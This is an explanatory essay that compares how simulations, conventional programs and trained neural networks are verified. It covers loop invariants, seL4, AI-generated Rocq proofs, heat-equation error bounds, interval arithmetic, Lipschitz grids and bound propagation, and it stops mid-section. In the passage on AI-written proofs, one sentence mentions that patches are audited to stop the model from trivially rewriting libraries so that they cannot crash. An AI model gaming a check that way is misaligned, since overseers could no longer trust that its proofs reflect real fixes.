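# Verifying what a trained neural network computes, compared with simulations and conventional programs

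## What it means to check a simulation, a program and a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer tunes until the formula's outputs fit a collection of examples. Verifying a trained network means establishing what that formula does on inputs nobody has tried, and how wrong its outputs can be. Engineers have long had ways to verify numerical simulations, such as those behind weather forecasts, and conventional programs, which people write line by line. These methods only partly apply to networks, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

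Much of the difficulty starts with the word "correct", which has a different meaning in each case.

A simulation approximates the solution to a set of equations. To work out the path of a falling ball, a physicist writes down the law of motion, and a program calculates the ball's position in short time steps of, say, a hundredth of a second. The equations have an exact solution that doesn't depend on the program, so a correct simulation is one that comes close to that solution. The error from using finite steps, called the discretisation error, shrinks as the steps get shorter.

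In the best case, a conventional program has a specification that defines precisely which outputs are acceptable for each input. For example, a sorting program must output the same items it was given, with no item smaller than the one before it. A program that breaks this rule on even one list is wrong, even if it sorts every other list correctly.

A trained network can usually be checked only against examples. Someone who wants software to tell cats from dogs has no equation or specification for a cat, only a few thousand labeled photographs. They hope that a formula that fits these photographs will also fit new ones. The correct label for a new photograph is the one a careful person would choose.

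### A network small enough to read

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (which also counts as a weight), and then usually applies one more simple operation to the result. A common choice is ReLU, the operation max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer takes the results as its own inputs. Here is a complete network with one input, x, and two ReLU neurons:

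```
f(x) = v1·max(0, w1·x + b1) + v2·max(0, w2·x + b2) + c
```

The network has seven weights, which start at random values. The training program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training stops, the weights are fixed, and the map from inputs to outputs that they produce is the learned function.

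Suppose the examples pair numbers with their absolute values, so that 3 goes to 3 and −3 also goes to 3. A perfect answer exists, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is exactly the absolute value of x. Training would more likely stop somewhere near it, for instance here:

```
f(x) = 1.02·max(0, 0.98x + 0.01) + 0.97·max(0, −1.03x + 0.02) − 0.01
```

An input of 3 gives 2.999, and −3 gives about 3.007. Anyone can read all seven weights in this network and do the arithmetic by hand. But absolute values don't appear anywhere in the formula, so a reader who didn't know what the examples were would have to work out the network's purpose from the numbers. With seven weights, that takes a minute. A large language model does the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights, and nobody can work out their purpose by inspection.

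### How to prove a program correct

A program to find the largest number in a list makes a good contrast, since a person wrote it with that purpose in mind:

```
m = a[1]
for i = 2 to n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
return m
```

For any list with at least one item, the specification requires that the result is one of the items and that no item is larger. Without the first requirement, a program that always returned some enormous number could pass.

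A proof can show that this program is correct for every list, whereas testing it on a million lists would still leave infinitely many untried. The proof uses induction to show that "m is the largest item seen so far" remains true after each pass through the loop. A statement that remains true in this way is called a loop invariant.

- At the start, the program has seen one item and m equals it, so the statement is true.
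- Suppose the statement is true when the program reaches the next item. If that item is larger than m, it is larger than everything before it, and the program sets m to it. If it is not larger, m is still the largest, and the program leaves m alone. The statement is true again in both cases.
- The loop stops after the last item. At that point "seen so far" means the whole list, and the invariant has turned into the specification.

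This is a small example of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated set. The proof holds for ten items or ten billion, without anyone running the program. Writing it down also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, computer arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", and every "greater than" comparison with it is false. If the list begins with that value, the loop returns it, whatever follows. Someone has to exclude such lists in the specification or change the code.

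The proof is short because a person chose the program's parts. The programmer introduced m for a purpose they could state, and the invariant is little more than that purpose written as a sentence. Training doesn't provide parts with stated purposes. Researchers have trained small networks on a closely related task, finding the second-largest number in a list, and the result is a table of weights with no m in it.

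### From a loop to an operating system

The same method also works on real software, though with considerable effort. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code behaves as a high-level specification requires in every situation. They divided the proof by function, stating what must hold before and after each one runs. About 80% of the properties they proved concern preserving invariants.

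Those invariants are harder to prove than the one about m. An operating system keeps its queues of waiting tasks in linked lists, and an invariant may state that every backward link points to the right neighbour. The proof must cover not only the functions that edit the list but also any other code that writes to memory, since that code could damage the list by accident. To make such interference rare, Klein and colleagues moved device drivers and decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, and ran it with interrupts mostly switched off.

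They also wrote down the intended behaviour at more than one level of detail. The top level allows the scheduler, which decides what runs next, to pick any task that is ready. A more detailed level fixes the rule for picking one, and the C code carries out that rule with actual data structures. The proof shows that each level does only what the level above it permits, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware all work correctly.

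Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C are verified by 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. The group estimates that design, code and proof together took about 25 person-years. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly two person-years to building the kernel and twenty to verifying it. Verification has continued, and in August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) completed the proof that seL4 on AArch64 processors keeps an application from learning information without permission.

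Language models have now changed how much work formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

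The project avoids hand-written specifications by borrowing from fuzzing, a kind of testing that feeds a program random data until it crashes. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the pipeline compiles the library and harness into one program, with extra checks that turn silent memory errors into visible crashes. Software then generates a theorem stating that this program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The project penalises and audits patches to discourage Claude from rewriting the library into something that trivially cannot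 crash.

The pipeline handled 239 harnesses in this way and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only on inputs tens of megabytes long. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. Nobody needs to read these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid one and the language model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction*. People still have to trust the checker, the mathematical model of the processor and the operating system, and the theorem's wording.

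Lim and colleagues criticize the project over its wording. A fuzz harness usually calls the library in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Its read function wrongly limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. With 64 bytes of data and two reads of 40 bytes each, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is valid even though ordinary users of the library can still hit the bug. As a remedy, Lim and colleagues have written harnesses, covering 29 libraries, that are meant to allow every legal order of calls. They concede that proving things about these harnesses will be harder.

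The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have a bug of this kind. The logical point still holds, and it means the newer theorems compare less favorably with the seL4 proof than the raw numbers suggest. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's C code is supposed to do, while most of the newer theorems show only that the code doesn't crash along one path. Some harnesses test for more, such as whether decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

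The proofs are also limited to programs for RISC-V, a processor design that is simpler to model than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. That limit may not last long. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program eight days after Anthropic's announcement, and believes it is the first published.

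Plenty of conventional software has never had a specification. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) notes that Python has a manual but no precise definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean, another language for machine-checkable proofs, test the copies against the originals, and prove theorems about them. With 16% of the code done, they have 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. So a missing specification does not by itself prevent proofs about software. But an agent can make a good guess at what a CPython function is for from a name like `get_len_of_range`, while a trained network's weights have no names to guess from.

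### Some terms

The two-neuron network above is useful for pinning down a few words that people often use loosely.

*Average error* is error averaged over a distribution of inputs. On inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, that network's output differs from the true absolute value by about 0.0034 on average. (Researchers often average the square of the error instead, which gives mean squared error.) *Uniform error* is the largest error on any input in a stated set. For the same range it is 0.0196, nearly six times the average, and occurs at x = 0. If the specification requires an error below 0.01 everywhere in the range, x = 0 is a *counterexample*, an input on which the system violates its specification. Random testing could easily miss this violation, since the error exceeds 0.01 on only about one input in a thousand.

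The words "in a stated set" matter too, because the error can be much larger outside that set. For large positive x, the network's output grows by 0.9996 for each unit of x instead of 1. The resulting error is small between −10 and 10 but reaches 400 at x = 1,000,000.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can determine whether any property holds. A program that reports "proved" after trying a thousand random inputs is not sound. A verifier that calculates the largest value each neuron can reach on its own and adds the two together is sound but incomplete. For inputs between −10 and 10, it correctly finds that the output never exceeds about 20. But it cannot determine whether the output ever exceeds 10.01, even though the true maximum is 10.0004, because its calculation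 leaves out the fact that the two neurons are never large at the same time.

Trying every input is a sound and complete check, but it is practical only when there are few enough inputs. A network that reads a single grey pixel with 256 possible shades needs 256 runs. For a picture of 28 by 28 such pixels, the number of runs has 1,889 digits.

The distinction between *verification* and *validation* varies slightly between fields. For a simulation, verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether the equations describe the world. A program that ignores air resistance can pass verification because it solves its equations for a falling object almost perfectly, yet fail validation because its predictions for a feather are badly wrong. For a network that tells cats from dogs, comparing its outputs with the labels on real photographs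 is validation. Verification isn't possible until somebody writes a specification to check the network against.

### The competing views

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a learned function:

- A trained network is a fixed formula, so people should prove things about it as they would about any other formula.
- The way to judge a network is to measure its error on data that its developers kept out of training.
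- Checkers should hunt for inputs on which the network fails, and base their confidence on how hard they looked.
- People should first find out how the network works inside, because an explanation is what makes a short proof possible.
- It is enough to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without a full proof and without averaging over sample runs.
- The network can stay unverified as long as something checks each answer, in the way that multiplying two factors confirms a factorisation.

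## Simulations: error that follows from known settings

Before running a well-understood simulation, a person can use little more than the step sizes to work out how large the error could be. Trained networks lack an equivalent, and all of these views respond to that lack. The heat equation is a good example of such a simulation because the whole argument fits on a page and anyone can check the result against an exact answer.

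### A cooling rod

Take a thin metal rod of length 1, with both ends kept at temperature zero. If u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, the heat equation is

```
u_t = k·u_xx
```

Here u_t is the rate at which the temperature changes, u_xx measures how sharply the temperature profile curves along the rod, and k depends on how well the material conducts heat. Under this equation, a point cools if it is hotter than the average of its neighbours and warms if it is colder.

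Suppose k = 1/π² and the starting temperature is sin(πx), a single hump with its peak in the middle. The exact solution is then e^(−t)·sin(πx), so the hump keeps its shape and shrinks. (Differentiating once in t gives −u, and differentiating twice in x gives −π²u, which multiplied by k is also −u.) At t = 1, the temperature in the middle of the rod is e^(−1), or about 0.3679.

Most equations that engineers care about have no neat solution like this. A simulation instead tracks the temperature at points a distance dx apart, at moments dt apart, and replaces each derivative with a ratio of differences:

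```
u_t   ≈  [u(x, t+dt) − u(x, t)] / dt
u_xx  ≈  [u(x+dx, t) − 2·u(x, t) + u(x−dx, t)] / dx²
```

Putting these into the heat equation and solving for the new temperature gives the explicit finite-difference scheme, with r = k·dt/dx²:

```
new u_i = r·u_(i−1) + (1 − 2r)·u_i + r·u_(i+1)
```

The simulation is this one line, repeated for every point and every time step.

Taylor's theorem gives the error of each replacement. The time ratio is off by (dt/2)·u_tt and the space ratio by (dx²/12)·u_xxxx, where the derivatives take their values at some nearby point. The scheme therefore departs from the true equation by at most

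```
(dt/2)·max|u_tt| + k·(dx²/12)·max|u_xxxx|
```

per unit of time. Numerical analysts describe this as an error of order dt + dx². For the heat equation these derivatives are largest at the start, so the starting temperatures are enough to work out both maxima, and nobody needs the exact solution. In this example the expression comes to dt/2 + π²dx²/12.

These small errors don't grow in later steps if r is at most 1/2, because the three coefficients r, 1 − 2r and r are then non-negative and add up to 1. Each new temperature is therefore a weighted average of old ones, and each new error is a weighted average of old errors plus the small amount that the latest step adds. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the total error at time t is at most t times the expression above.

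This is an *a priori bound*, a limit on the error that follows from the settings alone, before anyone runs the computation. It is also a limit on the uniform error, since it applies at every grid point. Here is how it compares with the actual error in the middle of the rod at t = 1:

| dx | dt | Time steps | Computed temperature | Actual error | A priori bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
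| 0.1 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.3635 | 0.0044 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.3668 | 0.0011 | 0.0071 |
| 0.025 | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.3676 | 0.0003 | 0.0018 |

Halving dx and quartering dt makes both parts of the error four times smaller, and the actual error does fall about fourfold each time. The bound is more than six times the actual error because it is calculated as if the two parts add up and never shrink, but they partly cancel and shrink as the rod cools.

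The condition on r keeps small errors from growing. In the lecture notes *FTCS Solution to the Heat Equation*, Recktenwald considers a small zigzag error that alternates in sign from one point to the next. Each time step multiplies it by 1 − 4r, so it grows if r is above 1/2. Halving dx to 0.025 in the second run in the table, while leaving dt at 0.01, might seem like an improvement, but it raises r to 1.62, and each step then multiplies the zigzag by about −5.5. Over 100 steps the error grows by a factor of more than 10^73, enough to turn an error in the seventeenth decimal place into a number with more than 50 digits. The theory therefore predicts from the settings alone that the finer grid will ruin the answer.

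The predicted rate is also a good test for bugs. Recktenwald ran a program for nearly the same rod on six grids, from 8 points up to 256. The average error fell from 0.006 to 0.000005, and the ratio of each error to the previous one rose from 0.225 to 0.2485, close to the predicted 0.25. A programming mistake would often change that ratio, even if the output still looked like a cooling rod.

### The Lax equivalence theorem

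The argument about averages is specific to this scheme. Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, proved a general version, now known as the Lax equivalence theorem. It connects three properties of a scheme:

- A scheme is *consistent* if it approximates the intended equation, and not some other one, as the steps shrink.
- It is *stable* if there is a fixed limit on how much it can amplify any part of the starting data, however small the steps are.
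- It is *convergent* if its results approach the true solution as the steps shrink, whatever the starting data.

The theorem applies to linear problems that are properly posed, which roughly means that a solution exists and changes only slightly when the starting data change slightly. For such a problem, a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable.

This is useful because convergence is about the true solution, which people usually don't have, while consistency and stability can be checked by doing algebra on the scheme. The proof that they guarantee convergence is similar to the argument about the rod. Each step introduces a small error, stability limits how much later steps can amplify it, and the total error goes to zero as the step size does.

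The theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't give a rate, so the fourfold improvement still has to be derived from Taylor's theorem. Lax and Richtmyer also assumed infinitely precise arithmetic. The equations for air and water are nonlinear, and the online appendix *Lax Equivalence Theorem* notes that general results for nonlinear equations are limited. People use the standard stability tests anyway. Lax and Richtmyer remarked in 1956 that those who made real calculations had often done so, "so far apparently without misfortune".

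### Finding the error from two runs

Engineers can often estimate the error without knowing the true answer or the derivatives. Suppose the error in the second run above is E. In theory, the error in the first is about 4E, so the two results should differ by about 3E. They differ by 0.3668 − 0.3635 = 0.0033, so E is about 0.0011, which matches the actual error in the table.

Adding E to the second result gives 0.3679, or 0.367895 with more decimal places. The true value is 0.367879, so one subtraction and one division have made the answer about 70 times more accurate. The third run is a check on the estimate, since its error should be a quarter of 0.0011, and it is.

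This method is called Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who developed finite differences to study stresses in masonry dams. ThatsMaths' *The Power of the 2-gon* (2022) describes how he illustrated it with π. A square drawn inside a circle gives an estimate of 2.828, and a hexagon gives 3. Because the error shrinks in proportion to the square of the number of sides, the two estimates can be combined to give 3.137, which is as accurate as the estimate from a 35-sided polygon.

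The method also works on practical problems, though the results match theory less closely. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a guide on NASA's website, applies it to a simulation of an air inlet in supersonic flow. The simulation calculates the pressure recovery, the share of the incoming air's pressure that the inlet preserves. Three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The simulation uses a second-order method, so in theory the error should shrink in proportion to the square of the grid spacing, but the three results imply an exponent of 1.79 rather than 2. The guide attributes the difference to factors such as uneven grids, shock waves and the turbulence model. Using the observed exponent, it extrapolates to a pressure recovery of 0.97130 and, with a safety factor of 1.25, reports an error band of about 0.1%.

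That error band is an unproven estimate. Phillips and Roy (2014) stress that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the grids are fine enough for the error to follow its theoretical pattern. Even a rough check of this requires at least three grids, so the NPARC guide recommends a safety factor of 3 when only two are compared. The guide also warns that the method is invalid near a shock, where the flow changes abruptly and Taylor's theorem doesn't apply.

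### Rounding error and interval arithmetic

Besides the error from finite steps, simulations have rounding error, because computers round nearly every result, usually to about 16 significant digits. This rounding is harmless in most calculations. A common check is to repeat the calculation with more digits and see whether the answer changes.

Rump (2010) describes a formula that he built in the 1980s to defeat this check:

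```
f = 333.75·b⁶ + a²·(11·a²·b² − b⁶ − 121·b⁴ − 2) + 5.5·b⁸ + a/(2b)
```

For a = 77617 and b = 33096, an IBM mainframe gave 1.172603 using about 8 digits, 1.1726039400531 using 17, and 1.172603940053178 using 34. The true value is about −0.8274, so all three results have the wrong sign. Some of the terms are as large as 8 × 10^36, and they should cancel to leave exactly −2, which is then added to the small fraction at the end. Preserving that −2 takes about 37 digits. At all three precisions the large terms happened to cancel to zero, so the computer returned only the fraction.

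Interval arithmetic avoids this kind of false agreement. The program replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and calculates with the ranges:

```
[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
```

To multiply two ranges, interval arithmetic takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the final range must contain the true answer. For Rump's formula in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, the range is more than 10^21 wide. That is too wide to be useful as an answer, but it correctly shows that none of the computed digits can be trusted.

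The ranges are often too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is zero, but the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. The incomplete verifier in the previous section also produced too wide a range, because it did not account for the link between its two neurons. A standard remedy is to split the input range into small pieces and handle each one separately. In *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, Tucker (2005) states the theorem that, for well-behaved functions, the excess width shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces.

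Methods of this kind can produce an *a posteriori bound*, a limit on the error worked out from the computed answer. A typical method starts with an ordinary approximate solution. The computer then uses guaranteed arithmetic to check the conditions of a theorem. If they hold, a true solution lies within a certain distance of the approximate one. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive. Such a method is called sound but incomplete. Rump's stated goal is for these methods to take at most about ten times as long as the best ordinary ones, for certain classes of problems.

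### What has no counterpart in a network

A network has settings too, such as the number of neurons and the number of training examples. But there is no known guarantee that doubling either one will cut a trained network's error by a certain factor.

The two-neuron network from the previous section has enough neurons to be perfect, but training left it with slightly wrong weights. A third neuron might help, make no difference or make things worse, depending on where the next round of training stops. In the rod simulation, by contrast, the scheme's coefficients follow from the equation rather than from training, and changing dx has a known effect on the answer.

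Mathematicians have proved rates of improvement for networks under extra assumptions, typically that the desired function is smooth in a precise sense and that training finds the best weights or close to them. For the rod, the heat equation supplies the limits on u_tt and u_xxxx. For a network that labels photographs, nobody has an equation for how smooth "cat" is as a function of the pixels, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Developers find that average error tends to fall in a regular way as networks and datasets grow, but they have no theoretical rate to compare it with, whereas the inlet's observed power of 1.79 could be compared with the theoretical 2.

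Richardson extrapolation fails on neural networks for the same reason. Comparing the outputs of one network with those of another twice its size would reveal the remaining error only if we knew how the two networks' errors were related. If both had learned the same mistake from the same photographs, the difference would be zero however large the error was.

One exception is a network trained to solve the heat equation. Anyone can check its output against the equation, as with a simulation, by substituting it in and seeing how well it fits.

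### Where simulations lose their guarantees

The comparison so far flatters simulations, because the rod is close to the best case.

The error bound covers only the solution of the equation, and a real rod can differ from that solution. If the true value of k for a piece of metal is 5% higher than the value in the program, the real temperature in the middle at t = 1 is 0.3499, not 0.3679. That error of 0.018 is about 16 times the discretisation error in the second run, and refining the grid will not reduce it. Only measurements of the metal can reveal it, so this is a question of validation, where a simulation has no automatic advantage over a network.

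Weather and climate models have a deeper version of this problem. Many clouds are much smaller than the cells of a global model's grid, so the model can't simulate them from the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes the usual solution, which is to replace such processes with a simpler mathematical description, called a parametrisation. The parametrisation's constants may have no direct physical meaning, and modellers may choose them for reasons outside mathematics and theory. Modellers often adjust some of these constants until the model's output matches observations, which is a small-scale version of training.

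These adjustments also weaken the argument from refinement. A cloud formula tuned for cells 100 kilometres wide may be wrong for cells 10 kilometres wide, where the grid starts to resolve some of the clouds directly. Modellers who refine the grid then have to change the formula too, so successive runs no longer approximate a single set of equations. There is then no reason to expect a fourfold improvement, or even a steady one.

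Chaos also limits what a simulation can predict, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially until they are as large as the quantity being predicted. If errors in a weather model double every two days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 20 days. To compensate, a second-order method needs steps about 32 times smaller in time and in each of the three dimensions of space, which takes about a million times as much computation. The errors in the initial measurements would still grow 1,000-fold. So a simulation can converge mathematically and still fail to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Neural networks that forecast the weather have the same limit, since it comes from the atmosphere.

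Arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds can prove facts about a chaotic system's overall behavior even when no one can follow a single path accurately for long. Rump lists, for example, a 1998 computer-aided proof that the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, are chaotic.

Discretising a nonlinear equation can also introduce a false solution, which can't happen with the rod. Rump gives the example of Emden's equation, −Δu = u², which models a heated metal band. Mathematicians have proved that its only non-zero solution on a rectangle is symmetric. Rump divided a long, thin rectangle into a grid of 64 by 32 cells and found a solution of the discretised equations that is plainly lopsided. He used guaranteed arithmetic to prove that the discretised equations really do have this solution, so it isn't a rounding error, but it doesn't approximate the solution of the original equation.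 Anyone who checked only that the computed numbers satisfied the discretised equations would have accepted it.

Tucker, who works on guaranteed computation, writes that even a seemingly simple numerical algorithm is "virtually impossible to analyze" for accuracy, because the analysis would have to follow every rounded operation. He considers any medium-sized program out of reach and names weather prediction as the prime example. He is referring to complete guarantees that include rounding, and the convergence tests above still provide useful evidence without them. Most simulations in daily use therefore come with estimates of their error rather than proofs.

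### Whether simulations are opaque too

Philosophers of science have argued that large simulations are themselves black boxes. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to examine step by step.

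The philosopher Eric Winsberg emphasizes the judgement that goes into a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable". People choose approximations partly to suit the available computers and programming languages, and deciding whether to trust the results takes many kinds of expertise. According to the same entry, Johannes Lenhard sees this style of modelling as a new scientific method.

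The natural reply is that this opacity is different in kind from a network's. The third run of the rod simulation makes 15,600 temperature updates. Nobody will read them all, but a person can still know how wrong the result can be, because the a priori bound covers every update at once. The same would be true of a trillion updates.

This reply is right about the rod and mostly right about the inlet. It works much less well for other simulations, such as agent-based ones, which are common in the social sciences and have no equation for the system as a whole. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, coloured squares on a board move according to their preferences about their neighbours, and even mild preferences lead to a fully segregated board. Humphreys points out that the large-scale patterns in models like this often appear only when someone runs them. People can prove that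 the program follows its rules, but they can't prove a bound like the one for the rod, because there is no exact solution for the program to approach as its steps get smaller.

Climate models fall between such simulations and neural networks. People chose some of their tuned constants because those values made the output fit, much as training sets a network's weights. But a climate model has far fewer constants than a network has weights, and each constant belongs to a named process, such as the conversion of cloud droplets into rain. A scientist can therefore ask whether a constant's value is physically plausible, a question that usually has no meaning for a single weight among the billions in a language model.

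In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that simulations are opaque to some degree but argue that people can still gain knowledge from them if the process that produces the results is reliable. They call this view *computational reliabilism* and give four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether a result survives changes to the model), a track record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that much of their argument extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist to support it.

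Most of that list could apply to a trained network. Developers can compare its outputs with real data, vary its inputs, record its failures and consult experts, but they can't verify it because it has no specification. On this account, opacity alone does not separate simulations from trained networks, and a heavily tuned climate model is closer to a network than the rod simulation is. The two fields also share a concept of opacity. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Jenna Burrell's influential account of machine learning distinguishes three kinds of opacity, one of which is a variant of Humphreys's.

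A further difference emerges from Humphreys's dispute with his critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who asked what would change if mathematicians discovered new functions that solved a simulation's equations exactly. Humphreys answered that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. That seems right for the rod, since a reader can learn everything from e^(−t)·sin(πx) that they could from the simulation, and more. But it is right only because the formula is short. A trained network is already an exact formula for the function it computes, with no steps in space or time left to refine, yet it is still opaque.

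## The case for proof: a trained network is a fixed formula

Researchers in formal verification start from the fact that people can prove theorems about a formula without understanding it. They accept that training is unpredictable, but it ends before anyone relies on the network, and from then on the same input always gives the same output.

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent from around 2000, Zakrzewski blamed the poor reputation of neural networks on people confusing training with operation. He argued that a trained network, like a look-up table, is just a way to store a function of several variables, and should be no harder to certify for use in an aircraft than one. He excluded networks that keep learning in flight, because they can give two different answers to the same input.

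Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, makes a similar point by writing out a small network as an ordinary program. Each neuron takes two lines:

```
h1 = -0.31*x1 + 0.99*x2 - 0.63
h1 = 0 if h1 < 0 else h1
```

Unlike the program that finds the largest number in a list, this one has no loop, so nobody needs to find a loop invariant. The difficulty is that each ReLU is an "if" with two branches, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 paths, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification methods for networks are largely ways to avoid following these paths one at a time.

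### A grid of test points

An early method was to test the network on an evenly spaced grid and prove that nothing surprising can happen between the grid points. This requires a limit on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If K is a Lipschitz constant for f, then for any two inputs

```
|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ K · (distance from x to x')
```

Suppose K is 10 and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). To know every output to within 0.1, a tester needs a grid point within 0.01 of every input. The points can then be 0.02 apart, so an axis of length 1 needs 50 of them. A network with two inputs needs 50², or 2,500, test runs. One with five inputs needs about 3 × 10^8, which is still manageable for a small network.

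Zakrzewski's main example was fuel gauging. The inputs might be three numbers that describe the fuel's surface in a tank, and the output is the quantity of fuel. Traditional software looks up the quantity in a table and interpolates between the entries. An interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest entries around it, so engineers can read the limits of the output from the table, but they can't read them from a network's weights. In Zakrzewski's view, this was the only real difference between a table and a network for certification, and the grid removes it.

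He also showed how to calculate K from the weights. One of his formulas multiplies the size of each neuron's output weight by the size of its input weights and adds the products. For the two-neuron network that approximates the absolute value, this gives 1.02 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 1.03, or about 2.

That is enough to prove a limit on the network's error for every input from −10 to 10. The true absolute value changes at a rate of at most 1, so the network's error changes at a rate of at most 3. With 3,000 test points spread evenly over the range, every input is within 0.0034 of one of them. The error at the test points never exceeds 0.0196, so the error anywhere in the range is less than 0.0196 + 3 × 0.0034, or about 0.03. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) describes the same calculation with a look-up table in place of the absolute value.

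The guarantee holds only relative to the reference used in place of the true values. Zakrzewski extended the method to networks that estimate fuel from noisy sensor readings, using known limits on the noise and a computer model of the tank. He warned that if the tank model is inaccurate, the network will be inaccurate too.

One of the method's two weaknesses is that the calculated K is often too large. The two-neuron network's output never changes faster than 0.9996 per unit of input, but the formula gives 2 because it assumes both neurons can push in the same direction. In deeper networks, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If the calculated K is 100 instead of 10, a grid for five inputs grows from 3 × 10^8 points to 3 × 10^13.

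The number of points in the grid also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 inputs. At 50 points per axis, the number of test pictures has 1,332 digits, and even at two points per axis it has 237. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged that this growth limits the grid method to problems with few dimensions, and investigated a randomised alternative.

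### Sending a whole region through the network

In bound propagation, a verifier starts with a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. This avoids running the network on a grid of separate inputs. Even with 784 inputs, one pass takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, the same technique that exposes rounding errors in simulations. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is the table of weights and b the list of added constants. To find the largest possible y, take the upper limit of each input that has a positive weight and the lower limit of each input that has a negative one. The smallest possible y is the reverse:

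```
lower(y) = W⁺·lower(x) + W⁻·upper(x) + b
upper(y) = W⁺·upper(x) + W⁻·lower(x) + b
```

Here W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive weights set to zero. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

These ranges are always valid but often too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

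```
y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 − x2
z  = y1 + y2
```

Interval arithmetic gives a range of [−2, 2] for both y1 and y2, and therefore [−4, 4] for z. But x2 cancels, so z equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. As with x − x, the first range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats y1 and y2 as unrelated.

In a deep network this excess builds up quickly. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for part of a calculation that normally uses tighter bounds. This moved the final bounds by up to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by almost 800 with six layers.

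A method called CROWN fixes the problem in the example by keeping formulas instead of numbers. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each quantity with its formula in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs are left. For z this gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which simplifies to 2·x1. The verifier puts in the input ranges only after this simplification, and gets exactly [−2, 2].

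### Straight lines around a bent function

The substitution is exact as long as every step is linear, but a ReLU bends at zero. The bend doesn't matter if the neuron is stable, meaning that its input z keeps the same sign over the whole region. If z is never negative, the ReLU outputs z, and if z is never positive, it outputs zero. In both cases the verifier can replace the ReLU with an equivalent linear formula.

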